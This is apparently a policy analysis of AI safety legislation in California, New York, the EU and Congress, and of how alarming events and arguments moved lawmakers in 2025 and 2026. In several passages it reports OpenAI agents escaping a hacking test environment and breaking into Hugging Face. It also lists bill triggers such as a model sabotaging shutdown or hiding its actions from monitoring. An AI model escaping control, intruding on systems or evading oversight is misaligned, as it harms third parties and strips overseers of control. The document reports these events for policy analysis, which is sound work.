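Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the expert group. In its June 2025 report, the group described how tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. It recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own precautions but disclose them, report accidents and allow independent evaluation. The legislature followed the group more closely on letting companies design their own precautions than on having them checked.

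The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one and how it uses outside assessors. The law sets no standard for any of this, so a developer with a weak plan complies as long as it publishes and follows the plan. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state regular confidential summaries about models it uses only internally.

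An earlier, stricter version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in amendments dated 5 September 2025. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed protection for contractors, who include many of the outside testers a company hires. The amendments made assessments of internal models confidential and counted several kinds of safety incident only if somebody had been hurt. The Assembly committee explains that the amendments addressed opponents' concerns, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and two trade associations still objected, calling a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asking for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

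Even so, advocates won clauses that industry had not requested. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", provided the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Frameworks must also cover the risk of a model getting round oversight while the company uses it internally. The business groups complained about having to report regularly on internal use, but the requirement stayed in. These clauses are good evidence of influence, because loss of control is the worldview's most distinctive claim and hardly anyone else would have thought to legislate for it.

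The table compares these clauses with New York's law and with the federal bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act as introduced (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations, costing over $100m | 10^26; most duties only above $500m revenue | 10^26, costing over $100m | 10^26; duties only above $500m revenue | 10^26; duties grow with revenue and AI spending |
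| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with minimum contents set by government |
| Outside audit | Yes | None | None in the final text | None | Yearly; licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Yes, even if nobody is hurt |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protects employees who work on these risks | Employees and contractors, in an earlier print that the Assembly committee cites | No new protection | No new protection |
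| Liability for harm | Penalties and damages | None added | None added | None added | None added |
| Power to stop a model | Ban on unreasonably risky releases; shutdown capability; court orders | None | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | None | Temporary orders by the commerce secretary |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | $1m per violation per day; $10m for breaching an emergency order |

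### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before California finished SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, observed that California's law mirrored New York's bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it close to SB 53, removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and cut the maximum penalty by 90%.

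New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, rather than simply accepting the weaker text. Mondaq, a legal news site, reported in April 2026 that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring both the New York and Illinois frameworks.

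### Why the texts look alike

Some of the programme's proposals have survived partly because the same people keep working on them. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, and Economic Security California Action helped sponsor both of Wiener's bills. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026 and has proposed federal transparency duties, independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protection. Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's group, now works at Anthropic, and another contributor to Ziosi's report has joined the California office that receives incident reports. That office presumably benefits a good deal from hiring someone who has studied the law closely. But these moves also mean that a small group supplies the people who draft the laws and those who work for the regulator and the companies, which is the problem critics of the Washington fellowships described.

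Drafters copy definitions as well. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does, including the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion and the list of exceptions. But SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, while the federal bill covers any help that isn't publicly available and adds cyber weapons.

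The figure of 10^26 has the longest history. President Biden's executive order used it in 2023, and then SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act adopted it. It was somewhat more computation than the largest models of 2023 had used, and no experiment had shown that danger begins there. It is convenient because a company can tell before training whether the law will apply, and a legislator who borrows it doesn't have to defend a new number.

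The computing threshold becomes less reliable over time, however. The Assembly committee acknowledges that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing to build a model capable of catastrophe. SB 53 addresses this only by having the state's technology department recommend new definitions each year. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the threshold but not lower it. The official could therefore exempt companies whose models are no longer exceptional, but could not use this power to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing.

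Companies also prefer uniform rules. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that frontier AI safety "is ideally addressed at the federal level" and warned against a patchwork of state laws. A developer that already complies with California's law can comply with an identical one in Illinois at little extra cost, so it has less reason to oppose that law than to oppose a new clause. This makes it easier for advocates to pass the same text in other states, but harder to improve it. SB 53 already allows for national rules on incident reporting, since the state can accept compliance with federal standards that are at least as strict as its own.

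### Europe's law

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that pressed for one, and ChatGPT's release while the European Parliament was still amending the draft made the omission hard to defend. Companies resisted such rules. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, Time reported in June 2023. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, after lobbying by the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

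The compromise of December 2023 has two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to the California experts, quoted by the Assembly committee, the advantage of this design is that regulators can also consider what a model can do and how many businesses use it, and that a scientific panel can alert them to dangerous models below the threshold. The experts recommended similar flexibility, but SB 53 gave no official the power to apply it.

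Loss of control is more prominent in the rules for applying the Act than in the Act itself. The Act mentions it in the preamble, along with models that copy themselves. The Code of Practice, which Bengio helped to draft and the Commission published in July 2025, lists it alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. A week before the Code appeared, dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. Mistral then signed the Code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still comply with the Act in some other way.

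The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the limit would be about $600 million. California can demand at most $1 million for one violation, which is roughly half an hour of that company's sales.

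Critics of the AI safety movement may notice that Europe's provisions on catastrophic risk became enforceable before much of its protection against present harms, even though the Act originally covered only present harms. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Those duties cover discrimination in hiring, for example.

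### The bill in Congress

On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would preempt, or override, state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office wrote that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. One of the sponsors' stated aims was to make the rules uniform, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). State attorneys general could still have sued companies, but the federal government could have frozen any such case by filing its own, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

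The sponsors then introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The official announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and the legislative record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) both date it to 23 July. A law firm's survey, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), gives June, which is when the wider draft came out.

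The bill would require much more than disclosure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about safety incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending across three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending, would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department and give it unredacted records at any time. Because the upper two tiers require revenue as well as spending, a company that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. That seems a mistake in a bill that addresses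 loss of control, since a model can escape even if its developer has no customers.

The verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. This is a real standard, which SB 53 lacks, but a lenient verifier could pass almost anything under it, because the odds of catastrophe are so uncertain and a developer can always claim enormous benefits. The bill discourages such leniency by threatening to revoke verifiers' licences if models they approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards.

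A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. Bengio and colleagues wanted the government to have the power to halt development. These orders would grant part of that power, but they are meant for emergencies and could hardly support a long, planned slowdown. According to Crowell & Moring, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a rival bill of September 2026, would go further and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency was in place to protect the public.

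The FRONTIER Act would also restrain the government. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. Under the act, a company would be told the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and would get a hearing at which the secretary had to justify it. An AI company could reasonably prefer that to the present arrangement.

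In return, states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a November report in Politico that Trahan was rewriting the bill. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which is known as floor preemption. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

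Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, so Trahan may be able to get a bill through the next House without him, but President Trump could still veto it. The version introduced in July had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Unless the outgoing Congress passes it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

Other proposals would bring back more of SB 1047. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. SB 1047's checks on customers of computing clusters do not appear in SB 53 or in the summary of the FRONTIER Act.

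### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and faced its first public test within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law. The group said OpenAI had breached its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, Nolan (2026) reported. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that an offence would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing California's laws. No public penalty appears to have followed.

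The episode still illustrates one change SB 53 made. Since the start of 2026, a critic who catches a company ignoring its framework can allege that it broke the law, rather than only complain. But only the attorney general can sue, so enforcement depends on whether that office has the staff and the inclination to interpret a company's technical promises.

Developers can also satisfy the law easily by promising less, because it makes their safety policies enforceable without fixing the contents. A developer can make a major change to its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, California had no obvious way to object under the law.

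A more serious gap appeared in the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under that threshold, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm generally has to be catastrophic. A model's deception of its own developer can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

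The September 2025 amendments had added some of those limits on what counts as an incident, so the earlier wording might have covered the attack. Wiener said choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly, but California had no right to be told.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, now wanted SB 53 to be stricter. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test models. It meant incidents in which a model could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI's own agents had just done roughly this. The FRONTIER Act would cover more, since it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident.

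It is hard to tell how many incidents companies have reported, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. A low total could mean either that there were few problems or that the law's definition of an incident excludes most of them.

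### Scored against the five aims

The movement's aims of 2023 and 2024 give a stricter measure than the number of laws passed.

| Aim | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act, if passed as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can see dangerous capabilities | Partly met | Largely met | Largely met |
| Outsiders check developers' claims | Not required | Partly met: the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Met for the larger developers |
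| Developers must stop when safeguards are lacking | Only if their own framework promises it | Met for signatories of the Code, on paper | Partly met, through emergency orders |
| States can slow or halt development | Not met | Partly met: recall from the European market | Partly met, for limited periods |
| Rivals are bound by agreement | Not met | Not met, though the Act binds every company that sells in the EU | Not met |

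The two American laws do best on the aim that burdens companies least, but even there they fall short of what the experts surveyed in 2023 wanted, which included reports of near misses as well as accidents. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone is a clear example of a near miss.

Europe's law scores better almost throughout, but the table partly hides a limit on the law's reach. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, which matters to American companies, but it can't stop a company in San Francisco from training the model or using it internally. Europe's power is therefore substantial if the main danger is a person misusing a released product, but much of the relevant power lies with Washington if the main danger is a model that escapes during training.

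### First step or substitute?

Supporters of the disclosure laws usually present them as a beginning. Ziosi calls SB 53 "a critical first step" that should generate evidence for later policy, and the American Enterprise Institute describes compulsory transparency as "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Their case is reasonable, because a legislature that fixed exact safety tests in 2025 might have required companies to keep running them long after they stopped being useful.

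The rival view is that politicians pass disclosure laws to avoid passing stronger ones. Events in 2025 support this view. The California legislature removed audits from a bill, and New York dropped a ban on dangerous releases. A governor who signs a law called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act can say he has dealt with the problem. The law also requires little change from the leading companies because, as Anthropic wrote in its letter, it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

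If disclosure is a first step, it should lead to stronger proposals and produce evidence that persuades people to support them. So far SB 53 has been more useful to later drafters as a template than as a source of such evidence. The FRONTIER Act reuses the law's definitions and adds the audits that California had dropped, along with a power to stop models. But Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, cited that week's escape of an AI system from its developer's testing environment and said such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors", according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. SB 53 had failed to cover that kind of incident.

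The substitute theory has its own problem, because demand for stronger rules grew after the disclosure laws passed. That demand might have faded without the AI break-ins of summer 2026, but there is no way to test this. Congress has still not enacted the audits or the emergency orders, so the federal part of the first step remains a proposal.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would be the first national law on these subjects. Through preemption, it would bar states from going further in exchange for stronger federal duties. Under Trahan's November version, a state could still pass the audit requirement or release ban that its neighbours had dropped.

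## Do arguments or alarming events move politicians?

The AI break-ins of summer 2026, which SB 53 didn't cover, seem to have done more to win support for AI safety in Congress than years of research papers. 80,000 Hours, which has long argued for AI safety, thinks the break-ins and one researcher's resignation built more support for action there than anything else. The papers may still have mattered, because political scientists have mostly found that events and arguments play different roles.

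The best-known account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the US government. Kingdon described three processes that run largely separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals (often for years, with no particular crisis in mind), and elections or the public mood change what is politically possible. A law becomes likely when somebody joins the three in what he called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so officials mostly choose from proposals that already exist. Kingdon also thought a crisis rarely put a subject on the agenda by itself, and usually confirmed a worry people already had.

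Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, meaning sudden, visible harms or near misses that put an issue on the political agenda. Officials and the public learn of such an event at about the same time, so nobody has much chance to manage the news. The event gives a large advantage to people who already have a proposal drafted. After earthquakes, engineers and seismologists used the attention to press for safer building and more research. No comparable group pressed for changes after hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief money. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress took about 17 months to pass an oil pollution law that had been stuck for over a decade.

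### Alarm without an accident

In 2023, ChatGPT and two public statements persuaded many officials that advanced AI was a problem, though there was no accident that year. ChatGPT's launch had shown millions of people what the technology could do, and the statements gave them reasons to worry. The Future of Life Institute's open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed in May.

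A proposal's success depended a good deal on preparation. The pause letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies wouldn't pause on their own, but it came without a bill, and no government took it up. RAND and others had worked out a reporting requirement with a numerical threshold, and President Biden imposed it under an existing law. Licensing also had a plan behind it, but it needed Congress to act, and there weren't enough votes.

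This fits Kingdon's account well, but the fit may be weak evidence for it. Critics have long complained that one can sort almost any outcome into his three processes after the fact. A stricter test is whether the proposals that advance after a shock were drafted before it, and there is some evidence on that from 2026.

### From Hugging Face to the election

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The breach had an identifiable victim, which announced it before OpenAI had explained what happened.

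| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | Senior figures at AI companies sign a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
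| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 14 September | President Trump rejects calls for more federal AI regulation |
| 15 September | The Future of Life Institute holds its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar release their bill |
| Around the end of September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |

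The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. They wrote that industry and governments might need the option of buying time, and that competition made it hard for any company to do so alone, but they didn't propose a specific measure. Casar later used such statements to argue for something much stronger. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he said that if company heads say AI could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, it needs a federal agency, as nuclear technology did.

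Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours (International Business Times, *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he considered current models a fairly low risk.

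When Coxon resigned, he made an old argument that spread as if it were an event, though he revealed no new experiment or hidden accident. People probably took it more seriously than another open letter because he gave up his job to make it and colleagues who stayed agreed with him. It also came seven weeks after the break-in, when listeners had a recent example of AI agents doing something their developer hadn't intended.

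Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called Coxon's posts "highly concerning". They reminded him that Elon Musk, a much more famous person, had told him on his podcast more than a year earlier, in 2025, that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10 to 20 per cent. Musk's estimate shocked Cruz, but he then spent part of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI. Coxon's posts may not have changed Cruz's own estimate of the danger, but they led him to describe it on national television as something Congress should deal with.

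Other members reacted in the same week. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties urged their leaders that month to speed up AI bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments. The senators called specialists to their hearing, as Haas would have predicted. They heard from the president of METR, the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. An observer quoted by the blogger Zvi thought that most of the senators already knew the details of several incidents. One senator asked whether Congress should outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The observer, who shares the movement's fears, warned that this was one hearing with a few senators.

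### Was the kill-switch bill a reaction?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful models, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to use it. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the triggers include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that killed ten people or did $100 million of damage would also count. Both figures are far below SB 53's thresholds, and several triggers require no injury.

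Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, doubts that a government-mandated kill switch is the right answer to the Hugging Face breach. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports the concern that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The timing makes that plausible, but the text suggests otherwise, because a bill written in response to the breach would presumably cover it, and this one might not. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model.

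More likely, Lieu already had much of the bill ready and the incident gave him an occasion to introduce it. California legislators had passed a shutdown requirement in SB 1047 two years earlier. Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' legislation* reports that several AI safety groups backed the new bill as soon as it appeared. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, certainly predated the breach, because its sponsors had published a draft in June. The episode clearly illustrates Birkland's point that a crisis favours people who already have a draft. It also illustrates a weakness he would recognise, that a ready-made proposal may not fit the crisis that revives it.

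The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, although Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January. House Democrats had already elected him to their fourth-highest post, which should help him pass it in the next Congress if it fails in this one.

### The congressman and the book

The best example of an argument moving a politician is Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Zvi writes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, won Casar over directly. This is a second-hand report from someone who wants the book to succeed, but Casar's own words give it some support. In an interview published as WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he compared AI development to a race in which whoever crosses the finish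 line falls off a cliff. People who want to halt AI make the same argument. Someone who had only read about the break-in would more likely have asked for better-secured tests.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Casar wrote with Sanders, follows the same reasoning. It would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

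The book seems to have influenced what Casar proposed, but the break-ins seem to have had more influence on the timing. Coxon's resignation can't have prompted the bill, because Sanders and Casar had announced it five days earlier. But MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

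Soares noticed a similar change in his own meetings. He told the magazine Intelligencer in September that he had previously struggled to get lawmakers' attention. Then at least six representatives came to a meeting planned with one, and they asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" He thought it was the first time they had asked. The book had been out for a year, but the members had not been willing to spend an afternoon on its arguments before.

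The campaign group ControlAI has a more systematic record from Britain, where it briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. It found that very few were well informed, as Leticia García Martínez describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). By December 2025 over 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, but a year later the British government still had no AI bill. Legislators who accept a meeting may already be sympathetic, so the numbers don't show how many the briefings converted. They do suggest that patient explanation can get politicians to state a belief in public.

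Politicians can believe for years that AI is dangerous without making it a priority. Representative Brad Sherman of California was warning about superhuman AI in 2007. Legislators could take up hundreds of worthwhile causes but have time for perhaps five, and an argument that AI is dangerous doesn't give them a reason to drop one of those five for it this month. An alarming event gives them a much better reason to do so.

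### Agreement and salience

Polls show a similar gap among voters. Casar told WYSO that Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, had found that about 70 per cent of Americans favour an immediate ban on artificial superintelligence and 25 per cent oppose it. He didn't give the sample or the exact question. Respondents who have just heard superintelligence described as a machine that could escape human control have little reason to oppose a ban, and supporting one in a poll doesn't commit them to anything.

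David Shor, a Democratic pollster, asked more varied questions that September. In results that Zvi quotes, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80 per cent expected widespread job losses within five to ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after hearing about competition from China. But when Shor ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, AI came 22nd, roughly level with crime, even though its relative importance had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year.

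Politicians can infer from the 64 per cent figure that warning about AI is safe. The ranking is better evidence of whether voters would punish a politician who does nothing, and in September it suggested that few would. An issue's importance to voters can also fall as fast as it rises, which is one reason Kingdon's windows close.

### What voters decided in November

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and say voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring describe what seems to be the same finding in similar terms. But Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the question as about data centres alone. They report that 23 per cent called data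 centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor.

The difference matters because people have many reasons to dislike a data centre. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65 per cent opposed having one in their community. When the researchers asked people to explain in their own words, 28 per cent of answers mentioned environmental damage, 15 per cent quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry, which may or may not include fear of catastrophe.

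Data centres were also a political issue before the alarm of 2026. Associated Press' *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that electricity prices were already a key issue in the New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia elections of November 2025. In 2026 voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to restrict data centres. A ban on building data centres in Ohio includes no test for dangerous capabilities, and a company can train the same model in another state.

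Voters' views on AI and on data centres are partly connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data centre nearby, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. It also found that data centres were not the most important issue for voters.

Commentators tended to explain the result by the issue they work on. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the AI safety group Alliance for Secure AI, said data centres stood for people's fear of being replaced by AI as well as for rising energy prices. Lori Lodes of the environmental group Climate Power said the issue "really defined affordability". In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party and ideology, and the researchers suggest that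 Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have cost them votes. But this correlation is from before the election, and some voters may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres. 80,000 Hours guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash.

The safest reading is that voters elected many more members of Congress who want to regulate AI, but chose them mostly for other reasons. That may be enough for the AI safety movement, since members' votes count the same regardless of why they were elected. But members who won mostly on other issues have less reason to fight for a loss-of-control bill when the president threatens to veto it.

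### Whose problem gets solved?

The alarm brought the movement's most ambitious aims into Congress for the first time. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would need approval before deploying advanced AI, and the government could keep development paused until it had rules. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The Kill Switch Act would help make developers stop, and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would help governments see dangers.

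However, the AI-related bill that advanced most easily after the election was about infrastructure and prices. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to move forward with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Crowell & Moring say it would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres. Customers see what they pay for electricity every month, and senators can promise to lower it.

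Casar moves between the two kinds of problem. Three days after announcing the superintelligence ban, he gave an interview about mass unemployment and the "dystopic" plans of technology billionaires (Common Dreams, *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'*, 2026). In December he presented populist goals for the new majority and secured a weekly meeting with the incoming speaker (Birenbaum, *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*, 2026). He will have to decide which of his causes to raise in those meetings.

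The wider coalition has the same mixture of motives. The scheduled speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly included Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, two union presidents and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). A group that broad can draw a crowd and is hard to dismiss as partisan. But its members would probably soon disagree over a scenario such as a settlement in which companies compensated workers and kept training larger models.

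Sometimes alarm about one problem helps a proposal meant to address another. In November, a scandal over Nvidia and restricted chips reaching China renewed the push for export controls. Lau and colleagues report that the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. AI safety researchers had wanted tighter controls for years, and they may get them because of concerns about spying and smuggling.

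### More will, or better drafts?

Many campaigners think political will is now the main thing missing. Companies and governments already know roughly how to do much of what is on the 2023 list, such as outside audits and incident reports, but most of it still isn't required. On this view, another policy paper adds little, and the movement should focus on persuading the few hundred people who could act.

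The vote counts in Congress partly support them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if all Democrats agreed, they would be 11 senators and 31 representatives short. Trump dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "HOAX" in September. 80,000 Hours lists measures that might attract enough Republicans, including whistleblower protection and kill switches, and others that Congress could attach to bills the president can't easily veto. It thinks a real slowdown would take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face break-in.

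The opposing worry is that laws written after a shock are often bad. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, with little time for debate. The act gave officials surveillance powers that some had wanted for years. Thierer told Reason that the kill-switch bill could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. Anderljung and colleagues, who favoured regulation, had raised a similar concern in 2023.

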